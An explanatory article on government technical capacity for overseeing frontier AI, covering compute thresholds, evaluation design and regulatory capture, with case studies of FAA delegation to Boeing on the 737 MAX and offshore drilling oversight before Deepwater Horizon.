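# Government technical capacity and AI oversight after a crisis

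## What technical capacity is and who writes the details of a rule

Technical capacity is the staff, money, equipment and access to information that a government needs to judge a technology without relying on the companies that make it. Governments have needed it to regulate aircraft, oil wells, banks and company accounts, and they now need it for artificial intelligence, especially frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A legislature can pass a law on such a subject quickly when the public is alarmed. Somebody must then write the law's operative content, the parts of a rule that decide what a company must do in practice, such as thresholds, test methods and pass marks. Somebody must also check that companies comply.

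The companies often employ the people best placed to do this work. Governments' lack of expertise may be only part of the problem, although many conclude that they cannot oversee AI until they hire their own experts. A regulator full of excellent engineers can still lack the legal power to demand a document, and its superiors can decline to act on what the engineers find.

### From statute to test report

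Suppose a legislature passes a one-sentence law requiring developers to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities before release. Nobody can comply with that law or break it until other people have made many more decisions.

Someone has to decide which AI models a rule covers. The usual filter is the amount of computation used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. As Kumar and Manning (2025) explain in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, the European Union's AI Act places requirements on providers of general-purpose AI with "systemic risk", a class that includes systems trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A legislature can set such a threshold in the statute and keep control of it, or leave it to an agency that can change it faster. Either way, the threshold becomes outdated. The research group Epoch AI projects that regulators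 will have to cope with a large number of qualifying models or raise the threshold over time. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) proposes a limited use for the threshold, which is to identify models that deserve notification and closer scrutiny. Evaluations of those models, whose content the threshold does not specify, then help determine which safeguards are appropriate.

An agency would write the next layer, the regulation, which has to name the dangerous capabilities, such as helping to build a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks unaided. It also has to say whether "release" includes use by the developer's own staff. These are choices about how much risk the public should bear, and officials can make them with outside advice. An agency short of time or people can take the easier course of requiring testing "by appropriate methods" or "in line with recognised standards",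 which leaves the hard decisions to whoever writes the standard.

The details of a rule could be written by the agency's own scientists, a government testing institute, or a standards body, which is a usually private organisation whose committees write technical standards, often with many members employed by industry. Choices that look clerical can determine whether a model may be sold. Suppose a test has 100 hacking tasks, and a model has a one-in-ten chance of solving any of them at a single try. With one try per task, its expected score is 10 per cent. With ten independent tries per task, the chance of solving each one is 1 − 0.9^10, so its expected score is about 65 per cent. If the pass mark is "below 50 per cent", whoever set the number of tries has in effect decided whether the model goes on sale. The same is true of whoever decides which tools the model may use and whether testers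 first remove its safeguards.

Running the test and writing the report also require judgement. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, has a safety policy that sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of improvement in AI capabilities. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company said in a securities filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold, basing the judgement on what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". In a published assessment dated the day before, Anthropic had judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 fell short of the threshold, but called that judgement uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true. Anthropic had written the threshold, chosen what sort of evidence counted and decided whether it had met the threshold. The policy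 is the company's own, so Anthropic was not taking a decision that belonged to a regulator. Under a statutory duty, however, someone would have to take responsibility for the same judgement, and an official would have to be able to read the report and reject it. If nobody in government can repeat the test, or at least find its weak point, accepting the report amounts to filing it.

### Writing rules and enforcing them

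A government may be able to write a good test but unable to check that anyone runs it properly. In other cases, inspectors competently enforce a rule whose content came from the industry. Writing rules and enforcing them draw on the same kinds of resource but need different things from each.

| | To write the rule | To enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| People | Scientists and lawyers who can turn a danger into a test and a pass mark | Testers who can run the test themselves or find the flaw in a company's version |
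| Money | Funds for research, drafting and later revision | A steady budget for repeated checks and for lawsuits |
| Equipment | Computing power for trying out draft tests | Computing power and secure facilities for testing new models |
| Access | Data on how existing models behave and what safeguards cost | The model itself, with and without safeguards, and the company's records |
| Legal authority | Power to issue binding rules and amend them | Power to demand documents, delay a release or impose a fine |

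Technical capacity consists of people, money, equipment and access. Legal authority is separate, since a government can build up a lot of all four without gaining any power to compel. Agencies draft rules in bursts and can borrow people to do it, but checking continues for as long as companies release models.

AI regulators start at a disadvantage on most of these rows. *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief by von Knebel, lists budgets that are small beside industry's research spending, salaries that cannot compete, and intellectual property rights that keep relevant information inside companies. The brief argues that understaffed regulators come to depend on the companies they regulate for information and even for staff. More money would help with salaries, but it would not give regulators access to the information companies hold.

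### Four ways companies come to supply the content

In delegated certification, a regulator lets a company's own employees or a private body certify compliance on its behalf, as the US aviation regulator did with Boeing. The government writes the requirement, and people paid by the company decide whether the evidence meets it. If the imagined AI duty were certified this way, the developer's safety team would sign the test report in the regulator's name.

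Companies can also influence rules earlier, through privately written standards. Committee work on a standard takes years, and companies can afford to pay staff to attend. A regulator can then make the standard binding by naming it in a regulation, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. The European version is the harmonised standard, which the European Commission requests and cites in the EU's Official Journal. Products that follow it are presumed to comply with the law.

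A third-party audit, a check by an organisation outside both the company and the government, might remedy both of these problems, but much depends on who hires the auditor. If the company chooses the firm, pays it and can replace it next year, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. Where the standard is vague, the auditor also writes operative content by deciding how much evidence is enough.

The least visible way for an industry to shape a rule is to be the regulator's only source of information. Officials may draft every word themselves and still reproduce the industry's view, because all their data came from the industry. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* opens with the premise that the world cannot see what goes on inside AI companies, and announces a plan to embed independent evaluators with access comparable to that of the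 company's own risk staff. This would improve outside access, but the company could withdraw it unless a law required it.

There is still a good argument for letting companies take part. Regulators need to know what causes a harm, which fixes are feasible and what they would cost, and Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson (2004), in *Seeking Truth for Power*, point out that the best source is often the regulated firm. Firms readily share information that favours them and withhold the rest. The article treats an industry's silence as a collective action problem, because it lasts only while every firm stays silent. It also accepts that a close relationship between a regulator and a single firm may sometimes serve the public, if the firm discloses information that leads to better rules.

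In late 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text before the later stages of training. Anthropic's chief science officer then published his own company's curve. Kaplan (2026) remarked in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that AI companies rarely share such data. Each company still chose what to release and when, so a regulator who relied on the curves would be using evidence the companies had selected.

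Companies sometimes offer text for the statute as well. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the five headings, which include risk assessment, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators with the access of an employee. Some of these proposals would tighten oversight of Anthropic itself, so knowing who wrote a rule is not enough to tell whom it serves.

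### Regulatory capture and how to prove it

Regulatory capture means steering regulation towards the interests of the regulated industry and away from those of the public. The economist George Stigler gave the idea its most influential form in his 1971 paper "The Theory of Economic Regulation", although he never used the phrase there. *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, by Carrigan and Coglianese, explains his reasoning. Companies lack the state's power to coerce people, so they try to use that power to obtain subsidies, barriers to new competitors, curbs on substitute products or fixed prices. A company with a lot at stake will spend money on politicians to get these benefits, while each voter loses only a little and has little reason to follow the matter. Stigler therefore held that, "as a rule", industry acquires regulation and regulation works mainly for industry's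 benefit.

His evidence did not fully support his theory. He found that American states set stricter limits on lorry weights where railway hauls were short, and where lorries therefore competed with trains. But Carrigan and Coglianese note that states with long hauls may have had fewer people per mile of road, and so less reason to worry about heavy lorries. The theory also fitted poorly with the deregulation of American airlines and trucking a few years later, and with environmental rules that industry fought. Applied to AI, it would predict that large developers support testing duties too expensive for smaller rivals, which is a different problem from a test so weak that every model passes.

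In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) use the term "corrosive capture" for cases in which companies make a rule weaker than the legislature intended or the public interest would recommend. They also think that people allege capture far too readily. In their view, anyone who alleges it should first state what the public interest required, in a form that argument or evidence could refute. The accuser should then show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry intended this and acted on that intention effectively enough to explain an appreciable part of the shift.

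The required standard of public interest is hard to establish. Carpenter, in the online magazine ProMarket, suggests using the intent of the statutes a legislature has passed. This works less well for the imagined AI duty. If the legislature wrote "dangerous capabilities" without defining the term, there is very little intent to judge a test against, and a company could help fill the gap with a weak test without contradicting the law.

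Capture also comes in degrees. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter call capture strong if a regulation's benefits, minus its costs and the loss that capture causes, fall below the smallest net benefit that makes the policy worth having. Otherwise, capture is weak. A weakly captured testing rule is worth keeping and repairing, while a strongly captured one should be abolished or rewritten from scratch. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare.

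American agencies must consider every comment they receive on a proposed rule, and the law sets almost no limit on how much anyone may send. Wagner argues in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010) that, as a result, well-funded groups overwhelm agency staff with detail while poorer groups drop out. Wagner calls this information capture and holds that it can happen even when officials are determined to resist it, and even when the dominant participants are not trying to manipulate anyone.

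*Rulemaking in the Shade*, a study of the US Environmental Protection Agency's air toxics standards for more than 100 industries, found that industry had an average of 84 informal contacts with the agency per rule before the agency published its proposal, while public interest groups had 0.7. Industry also sent about 81 per cent of the formal comments and public interest groups 4 per cent, and the changes the agency then made favoured industry by four to one. These figures suggest that the agency listened to industry, but they don't show how many of the changes corrected real mistakes.

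A shared outlook between regulators and industry is harder to measure. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, argues that before 2008 American financial regulators came to believe that what the banks wanted was good for the public. ProMarket quotes his three mechanisms: regulators lean towards the views of people they see as part of their own group, people with higher status, and people in their social circle. Kwak admits that it is hard to show the resulting policies were clearly against the public interest, given what could have been known at the time. An AI testing institute may have to recruit from AI companies if the experts are there, and doing so would expose it to the same three influences.

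Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires intent, which excludes much of what Wagner describes. Moss and Carpenter report an argument by the political scientist Nolan McCarty that in complex fields even a public-spirited regulator has to rely on industry for information, and that the outcome may still be better than a ban or no regulation. The dispute is partly over the meaning of a word, but the choice of remedy depends on whether there is intent. Splitting officials' powers among several agencies makes collusion with companies harder, but if the problem is that officials know too little, it spreads scarce experts thinner and leaves each agency more dependent on industry. Finding a company's wording in an AI rule is therefore a reason to ask how it got there.

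### What a crisis does to the timetable

In research on regulation, a crisis is a disaster that people also see as a failure of oversight. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of *Policy Shock* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017), starts from the financial panic of 2008, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 and the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011. Each upset expectations about risk and brought criticism of the regulatory systems that were supposed to prevent it. Agencies, legislative committees and commissions then investigated the causes and argued over what to change. An AI crisis could be an accident or an attack. It could also be the sudden appearance of a capability that officials had thought was years away, if enough people took it as proof that existing oversight had failed.

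New rules do not always follow a crisis. In *Recalibrating risk*, the closing chapter of *Policy Shock*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) mention mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy as crises that may have produced no significant regulatory change. They chose cases in which some change typically did follow, so their work can be used to understand how rules change after a disaster, but not how often. The responses in the book range from cosmetic changes that cover for inaction to tighter standards and reorganised agencies.

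*Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, a conference presentation by Balleisen (2014), lists factors that shape regulatory change after a crisis: the severity of the harm, the presence of villains and victims, how close to home the event feels, whether similar events keep happening, and the government's prior investment in stalled reforms, which the crisis creates an opportunity to revive. The last factor bears most directly on technical capacity. A ministry that has already drafted a test can use that opportunity, while one without a draft has to get its text from somewhere else.

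Balleisen adds that the whole process often takes a decade or more because the causes are complex to assess and the policies complex to write, citing the response to the 2008 financial crisis. Public attention seldom lasts that long, and legislators who expect it to fade have reason to set short deadlines. Those deadlines arrive when experts are hardest to find, because the official inquiry, the agency and the companies all need them, and the companies, which have new duties to meet, pay better. Von Knebel warns that regulators under time pressure may find it difficult to tell good advice from bad, which leaves them open to information capture. AI developers already have testing procedures that they wrote for their own use. If an agency has only a few months and no draft of its own, developers will offer it one of these procedures, complete and already tried out on real models.

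## Boeing 737 MAX: when the manufacturer certifies for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation safety in the United States, has let manufacturers' employees do part of its certification work since its creation in 1958. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX led to a series of official reviews of that practice. On 29 October 2018, a MAX flown by Indonesia's Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. On both flights, software that Boeing had added to the new model repeatedly forced the nose down because a faulty sensor indicated it was too high. The FAA had left the last stage of certifying that software to Boeing's staff.

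### Three certificates

The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (2021) describes three approvals an airliner needs before it can carry passengers. A type certificate approves the design. A production certificate approves the factories and quality controls used to reproduce it. An airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The Federal Aviation Administration has delegated authority to Boeing to do work towards all three.

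The two crashes exposed a failure of type certification. The software behaved as Boeing had designed it to, so an inspector comparing either aircraft with its approved design would have found nothing wrong with it. In January 2024, a panel blew out of another MAX because the factory had built the aircraft badly, though its design was sound. The FAA's most visible sanction against Boeing was to withdraw its power to issue airworthiness certificates, which concerned only the approval of finished aircraft.

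### How Boeing employees act for the FAA

American law lets the FAA delegate examination, testing and inspection to qualified private persons. From the 1940s, officials appointed individual engineers at manufacturers to do this work. The present system, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), dates from 2009 and authorises a company to run a unit that acts for the FAA. Boeing selects and pays the members of its unit, but the FAA regards them as legally distinct from the company while they do delegated work.

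For a new model, Boeing applies for a type certificate and the FAA decides which safety rules the design must meet. The two then agree on certification plans, which set out how Boeing will show that each part of the aircraft complies. The FAA decides which parts it will check itself and which it will leave to Boeing's unit. Boeing's designers produce the evidence in either case. Once FAA engineers and unit members find that their assigned parts comply, the FAA issues the certificate. The FAA audits the unit and can reverse its decisions or withdraw the delegation at any time.

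In June 2012, Boeing asked the FAA to certify the MAX by amending the certificate it had first issued for the 737 in 1967. Under the FAA's Changed Product Rule, the review covered only the parts that had changed and those the changes affected. The Special Committee to review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process, in its *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), counted 93 certification plans, of which the FAA at first kept 58 and delegated 35 to Boeing. It delegated more as it grew more confident in the design and in Boeing's ability to manage the work. By 2016, the FAA had delegated 87 per cent of the certification, including the plans that covered the new software, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

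The FAA defends delegation by arguing that it leaves routine tasks to the company and frees scarce government staff for whatever is new or critical to safety. This works only if the FAA knows which parts of a design are new or critical.

### MCAS: how the software changed during certification

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing compensated with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a function of the flight control computer that could lower the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS was originally meant only for tight turns at high speed, where the MAX might otherwise have failed the FAA's handling requirements.

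Test flights began in January 2016 and showed that the aircraft also handled unacceptably near a stall, when the wings begin to lose lift. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, so it could act in ordinary flight. The change turned a relatively benign system into a much more aggressive one, according to the chairman's letter in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The FAA had commissioned this review from a panel of experts from NASA, the FAA itself and nine other aviation authorities.

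MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, vanes that measure the angle at which air meets the aircraft. It had no limit on its authority to contain the effects of a false reading. If a pilot trimmed the nose back up, MCAS reset after five seconds and pushed it down again for as long as the sensor indicated a steep climb. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that it did so more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian one. The same fault had appeared on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, when a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit recognised it and told the crew which switches to use.

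In its safety assessment, Boeing had treated the pilots as the main protection against such a fault. It assumed that they would react to a runaway stabiliser within four seconds and promptly trim the aircraft back. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that nobody had properly tested this assumption against the other cockpit effects of a failed sensor, including several alarms that could distract the crew from the moving stabiliser.

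Boeing's choices within the FAA's rules mattered as much as the rules themselves. The assessment classed one MCAS failure as "hazardous", which meant its probability could be at most 10^-7, or one in ten million. To meet that limit, Boeing multiplied the probability that the system would fail by 10^-3, the assumed probability that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its range of speeds and manoeuvres. A system with a failure probability of 10^-4, a thousand times the limit, could therefore pass. The reviewers called this approach non-standard and thought that the 10^-3 factor, which Boeing took from FAA guidance, was meant only for choosing which flight tests to run.

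They found a similar problem in a test of how the MAX flew when out of trim. The rule allows three seconds for the pilot to react. Boeing moved the stabiliser at 0.2 degrees per second, which displaced it by 0.6 degrees in that time. MCAS could move it at 0.27 degrees per second, which would have displaced it by 0.81 degrees. The FAA had written the requirement, but Boeing chose a test speed that made it easier to meet.

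### Why the FAA could not judge it independently

Boeing did not hide the existence of MCAS from the FAA. *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) reports from an audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general that the FAA's test pilots knew in the summer of 2016 that MCAS now worked at low speed, and that Boeing mentioned the change in briefings to other FAA staff but played down its importance. The FAA depended on Boeing to identify the significant changes from an earlier model. Boeing did not list MCAS among them, so the FAA's reviewers did not focus on it.

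The documents would not have corrected their misunderstanding. Boeing never updated the certification plans to describe the low-speed version of MCAS, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review. Many of its submissions were revisions of papers for the previous 737, and the description of MCAS was spread across several files. The FAA received only a summary of the analysis of what could go wrong, too late to influence the design, while the detailed assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal records. The FAA board that decides what training pilots need was also poorly informed, because the draft operating manual no longer mentioned MCAS.

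The FAA delegated certification of the flight control computer, including MCAS, to Boeing's unit in September 2016, six months after the redesign. The FAA had by then spent several years reviewing the design, which the Special Committee regards as reassuring, but for most of that time it was reviewing a weaker version of the software. FAA engineers did not fully understand MCAS until after the Lion Air crash, and they began asking Boeing detailed questions about it in January 2019.

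The FAA had few people to do this work. Its Boeing office had to certify the parts of each design that the FAA had not delegated to Boeing, and oversee Boeing's unit. When the international reviewers visited, the office had 45 staff, including 24 engineers. Six of the engineers were senior, and the reviewers could not establish how many of the other 18 were beginners. The office had two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, more than 60 for every engineer in the FAA office. The inspector general later counted 47 staff in the office, including 25 engineers and technical project managers.

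The ratio alone doesn't prove that the office was too small, because checking other people's work takes fewer people than doing it. The reviewers wrote that a shortage of resources "may have contributed" to having too few FAA specialists on the MAX, and that some of the office's engineers had limited knowledge of key technical aspects. They also noted that the FAA employed very few experts in human factors, the study of how people interact with machines, although Boeing's case for MCAS depended on how pilots would behave.

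Members of Boeing's unit knew more, but they could not speak freely to the FAA. Under Boeing's procedures, a member with a concern had to try to settle it inside the unit first. Members could contact FAA engineers directly only to clarify a method of compliance that the FAA had already documented, and they then had to give the unit a summary of the conversation. In a 2016 survey by Boeing, almost 40 per cent of the members who responded said they had experienced undue pressure.

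The reviewers observed that most aviation authorities delegate, and concluded that even extensive delegation is not unsafe in itself, provided that the FAA stays adequately engaged and supervises the work. But they thought the FAA had been too little involved with MCAS, and knew too little about it, to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed tests and analyses were adequate. They also believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. This judgement is counterfactual, but the reviewers were certification specialists who had spent two weeks examining Boeing's records. If they are right, the FAA had enough expertise to catch the problem, but did not apply it because nobody had recognised that MCAS needed scrutiny.

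### Where the reviews disagree

None of the main reviews disputes that the FAA and Boeing followed the established process, but they draw opposite conclusions from this. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that the regulatory system was fundamentally flawed, because the 737 MAX had complied with the rules and still crashed twice in under five months. The Special Committee took the same compliance as evidence that the system was effective but needed adjustment, and warned that dismantling delegation could endanger American aviation's safety record.

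The committee's best evidence was the fall in the air carrier fatality rate from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in 1996 to 0.6 in 2019, a period in which the FAA delegated heavily. But these figures cover American aviation, so they exclude the 346 deaths in the two crashes, both of which involved foreign airlines. The committee also asked people from across the industry and the FAA whether a completely new type certificate would have brought closer scrutiny or a safer aircraft, and all of them said no. Most of them worked within the system under review, and the committee described its approach as collaborative, with no mandate to find fault.

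The committee disagreed with the international Joint Authorities Technical Review about whether MCAS was new. The committee described it as an extension of an older Boeing trim system with 200 million flight hours of safe operation. The reviewers thought it should have been clearly flagged to the FAA's technical staff as new, because it worked and was built so differently from an earlier MCAS on a Boeing tanker. Delegating MCAS was ordinary practice if the committee is right, but on the reviewers' view it was the kind of system that delegation is supposed to give the regulator time to examine. The crashes support the reviewers, since the older system's safety record was little guide to how the extended version would respond to a false reading.

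In February 2021 the DOT Office of Inspector General, the Transportation Department's internal watchdog, took a position between the two. It blamed gaps in the FAA's guidance on adding new technology to old models, and found that the structure of Boeing's unit did not give its members enough independence. Like the international review, it did not recommend ending delegation. The same office's 2024 audit dealt with Boeing's factories and contained little about how the FAA approves designs.

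Only the House staff called the outcome regulatory capture. By Carpenter and Moss's standard for such accusations, the staff would have to show that Boeing meant to pull policy away from the public interest and succeeded. Boeing's deferred prosecution agreement of January 2021 is evidence of bad intent. The company agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion in penalties and compensation over a charge that it had deceived the FAA about MCAS. But a company has reason to deceive a regulator only if it expects the truth to provoke a reaction, which suggests that the FAA was not wholly on Boeing's side.

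Congress also encouraged the FAA to delegate more, through laws passed in 2012 and 2018. The 2018 law required it to set performance targets for streamlining certification, partly by making full use of delegation. If capture means departing from what the legislature intended, heavy delegation doesn't qualify. The FAA's ignorance of MCAS fits Wagner's idea of information capture better, since that can happen even to officials who are trying to resist it.

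### When the FAA had the evidence

By late November 2018, after the Lion Air crash, the FAA's own staff had estimated that the MAX would cause 2.68 deaths per million flight hours. That was about 27 times the agency's acceptable limit for airliners of one death per ten million hours. According to the Congressional Research Service, the estimate implied about 15 crashes over the life of the fleet without a software fix.

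After the first crash, the FAA had the legal power to ground the aircraft but chose not to. It had already ordered airlines to add a procedure for countering repeated nose-down commands to their flight manuals, and it judged that this would contain the risk until July 2019 while Boeing rewrote the software. The decision relied on pilots reacting correctly, an assumption that had failed in October. FAA staff had also written a report which found that independent readers of Boeing's safety assessment could not fully understand how MCAS worked. Managers were still reviewing the report when the Ethiopian aircraft crashed in March, and they never finalised it, telling the inspector general that events had overtaken it.

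Friction between FAA managers and specialists went beyond the MAX. In December 2020 the majority staff of the Senate commerce committee reported examples of FAA retaliation against whistleblowers. They also found that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reaction times while the MAX awaited approval to fly again, and that at least one FAA pilot appeared complicit. Hiring more engineers would not have fixed either problem.

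### The certification law of December 2020

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act 21 months after the second crash. Several of its provisions address what had gone wrong with MCAS. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about a design, including how automated systems can fail, and must keep doing so as they learn more. Failure to disclose can cost them up to $1 million per violation. The FAA may not delegate a system safety assessment until it has itself reviewed and validated the assessment's assumptions about human behaviour.

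The act also tried to strengthen the position of the people in Boeing's unit. Since January 2022 the FAA has had to approve or reject each person a company nominates, and the law now forbids interference with members' work. Boeing continued to choose its candidates and pay their salaries. FAA staff may no longer receive bonuses for meeting certification deadlines. Congress repealed the performance targets it had set in 2018 and authorised $27 million a year for three years to recruit and keep technical experts. That was roughly a tenth of the annual budget of the FAA's aircraft certification service, which was about $260 million at the time.

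The act took years to carry out. It required the FAA to make manufacturers adopt safety management systems, which are formal procedures for finding and reducing risks, with a final rule due by early 2023. The rule appeared in April 2024, and existing manufacturers have until May 2027 to comply. In September 2022, the FAA told companies to report allegations of pressure on unit members, but it approved Boeing's revised manual without enforcing its own demand that the reports include enough detail to judge each case.

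Two years later the FAA still had a backlog of such cases, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024). Of the 34 allegations Boeing had reported, the FAA had closed 14 after an average of 335 days, and the other 20 had been open for an average of more than 454 days. A Boeing employee who reported pressure could wait over a year to learn whether the FAA thought the complaint justified, which gives employees little incentive to report. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024) found that only 47 per cent of respondents to a May 2024 company survey agreed that schedule pressure did not lower their team's standards.

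### Losing the power to issue airworthiness certificates

On 26 November 2019 the FAA decided that only its own employees would issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX. It did the same for Boeing's 787 in February 2022 because of production problems. The change relieved some of the pressure on inspections, because the FAA made Boeing book them in advance. Previously, Boeing could submit an aircraft to its own unit at any time, with a delivery waiting.

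In August 2023, FAA officials began a request to return the power to Boeing. The official who drafted it said that the quality of Boeing's aircraft had steadily improved. The DOT Office of Inspector General fitted a trend line to that official's own data on 737 inspections and found that issues per inspection rose by 0.091 each month, or nearly three more issues per aircraft from December 2020 to July 2023. More thorough inspections could have produced the same rise, but the data did not support the claim of improvement. For the 787, the FAA had carried out only three such inspections. The managers behind the request did not know that colleagues were still investigating allegations of pressure on Boeing's unit. The FAA told the auditors that it had criteria for returning the power but could not produce them.

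Senior officials had not yet approved the request when, on 5 January 2024, a door plug (a panel that fills an unused exit) blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 MAX soon after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug to repair damaged rivets, and a photograph taken after they closed it shows no retaining bolts in three visible places. The FAA grounded some MAX aircraft for inspection and barred Boeing from expanding 737 production until quality improved.

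Boeing had delivered that aircraft at the end of October 2023, when only FAA employees could issue a MAX's airworthiness certificate, so a government inspector must have certified it. Taking final certification away from Boeing did not prevent the failure, which began with a repair earlier in production.

The FAA was not well placed to catch faults at that earlier stage because it had no good way of deciding where to send its inspectors. It carried out more than 300 audits of Boeing and its suppliers in three years, though its policy required only 54. But final assembly of the 737 and 787 involves over 6,800 processes, and inspectors largely chose what to examine based on their experience and whatever was happening on the factory floor. They seldom visited outside the weekday first shift. Boeing kept data showing which areas and shifts at its 787 plant had produced work that needed redoing,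 but FAA inspectors assessing risk there never asked for it. Nothing in the audit suggests that Boeing would have refused.

### What the alternating weeks can show

On 29 September 2025 the FAA (2025) again let Boeing certify some MAX and 787 aircraft, with the company and FAA inspectors alternating weeks. The FAA argued that its staff could then spend more time watching critical stages of assembly, a sensible aim after the door-plug failure. In the same year it renewed Boeing's wider authorisation for three years. On 17 July 2026 the FAA (2026) announced that Boeing could issue all airworthiness certificates for both models from 20 July, because eight months of data had shown "comparable production quality findings" whether Boeing or the FAA did the certifying.

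This was better evidence than the FAA had offered in 2023. A before-and-after comparison can't separate changes in inspection quality from changes in production quality, and both can occur over time. Because the two groups of inspectors alternated weeks, both examined aircraft built in the same factories during the same months. If Boeing's inspectors had been overlooking ordinary defects on a large scale, they should have reported noticeably fewer in their weeks.

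The FAA published no figures with its announcement, so outsiders cannot tell how many aircraft each side certified or how large a difference the FAA would still have considered comparable. It also did not explain who decided which aircraft went into which week. Both groups knew that their results would decide whether Boeing got its power back, so Boeing's inspectors had a strong reason to be thorough during the trial. The trial does not show how they will work under delivery pressure, with no FAA weeks left for comparison.

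Rare faults are even harder to detect this way. Suppose that one aircraft in a thousand leaves the factory with a fault as serious as missing bolts, and that each side certifies 200 aircraft. There is about a 67 per cent chance (0.999^400) that none of the 400 has such a fault, in which case the two sides' findings would look alike even if one side would have missed it. Similar totals can also mean that both sides overlook the same faults, such as those covered up by later assembly work. To measure what Boeing's inspectors miss, the FAA would have to re-examine a random sample of aircraft they had already passed, without telling them in advance which ones.

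The trial could not test how the FAA and Boeing certify designs, because every aircraft in it was built to a design that already had a type certificate. In 2021 the DOT Office of Inspector General recommended that the FAA update the Changed Product Rule, which the agency had used to assess the MAX, to address new technology in old models. The recommendation was still open as of June 2026.

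## Deepwater Horizon: an industry standard becomes the safety rule

American officials inspected offshore drilling rigs themselves but took many of their requirements from the oil industry. This was almost the reverse of the 737 MAX, for which the FAA set the requirements and let Boeing's staff judge much of the evidence. On 20 April 2010 the Macondo well, which BP was drilling in about 5,000 feet of water in the Gulf of Mexico, blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon rig. The explosion killed 11 workers, and more than four million barrels of oil escaped over 87 days. Within six months the government ordered every operator in federal waters to run a safety management programme. The core of that order was a 2004 document from the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's trade association.

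### One agency for leasing, revenue and safety

From 1982, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue, and enforced the safety rules. More drilling meant more revenue, and the commission President Obama appointed to investigate the disaster concluded that MMS had a built-in incentive to promote drilling (quoted in Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*).

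The Interior Department's Outer Continental Shelf Safety Oversight Board reported in 2010 that offshore leasing had nearly tripled since 1982 while the regulatory staff had shrunk by a third. The board counted 55 inspectors for 3,000 facilities in the Gulf and five for 23 platforms off the West Coast, according to a summary by the Society of Environmental Journalists. Each Gulf inspector had about 12 times as many facilities to cover as each West Coast inspector. Operators also pressured inspectors not to cite them for violations.

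MMS had trouble recruiting the best people because oil companies paid more. Government Executive's *Federal oil rig inspectors hit for lapses preceding BP spill* (2010) reports that when senior Interior officials asked two inspectors what they would do if the government took over the effort to contain the spill, both said they would hire a major oil company.

No federal rule covered some of the decisions that led to the blowout, so more inspectors alone would not have solved the problem. Cement seals the space between a well's steel pipe and the surrounding rock. A negative-pressure test checks the seal by lowering the pressure inside the well to see whether oil or gas leaks in. Federal regulations had no meaningful requirements for testing cement and did not mention negative-pressure tests. Halliburton, the contractor that cemented the Macondo well, used a mixture that had repeatedly failed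 the company's own laboratory tests, but an inspector who had seen those results would have had no federal standard to judge them by.

### The trade association as author and lobbyist

The American Petroleum Institute's (API) technical standards are used around the world, and the Interior Department had long adopted them as regulations. API is also the industry's main lobbyist in Washington. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011) concluded in *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of its final report, that the lobbying had compromised the standards. One industry representative told the Commission that API's safety standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost every operator could easily reach. The Commission did not measure how the standards had changed, so this claim rests on testimony, though the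 representative had little reason to disparage the industry.

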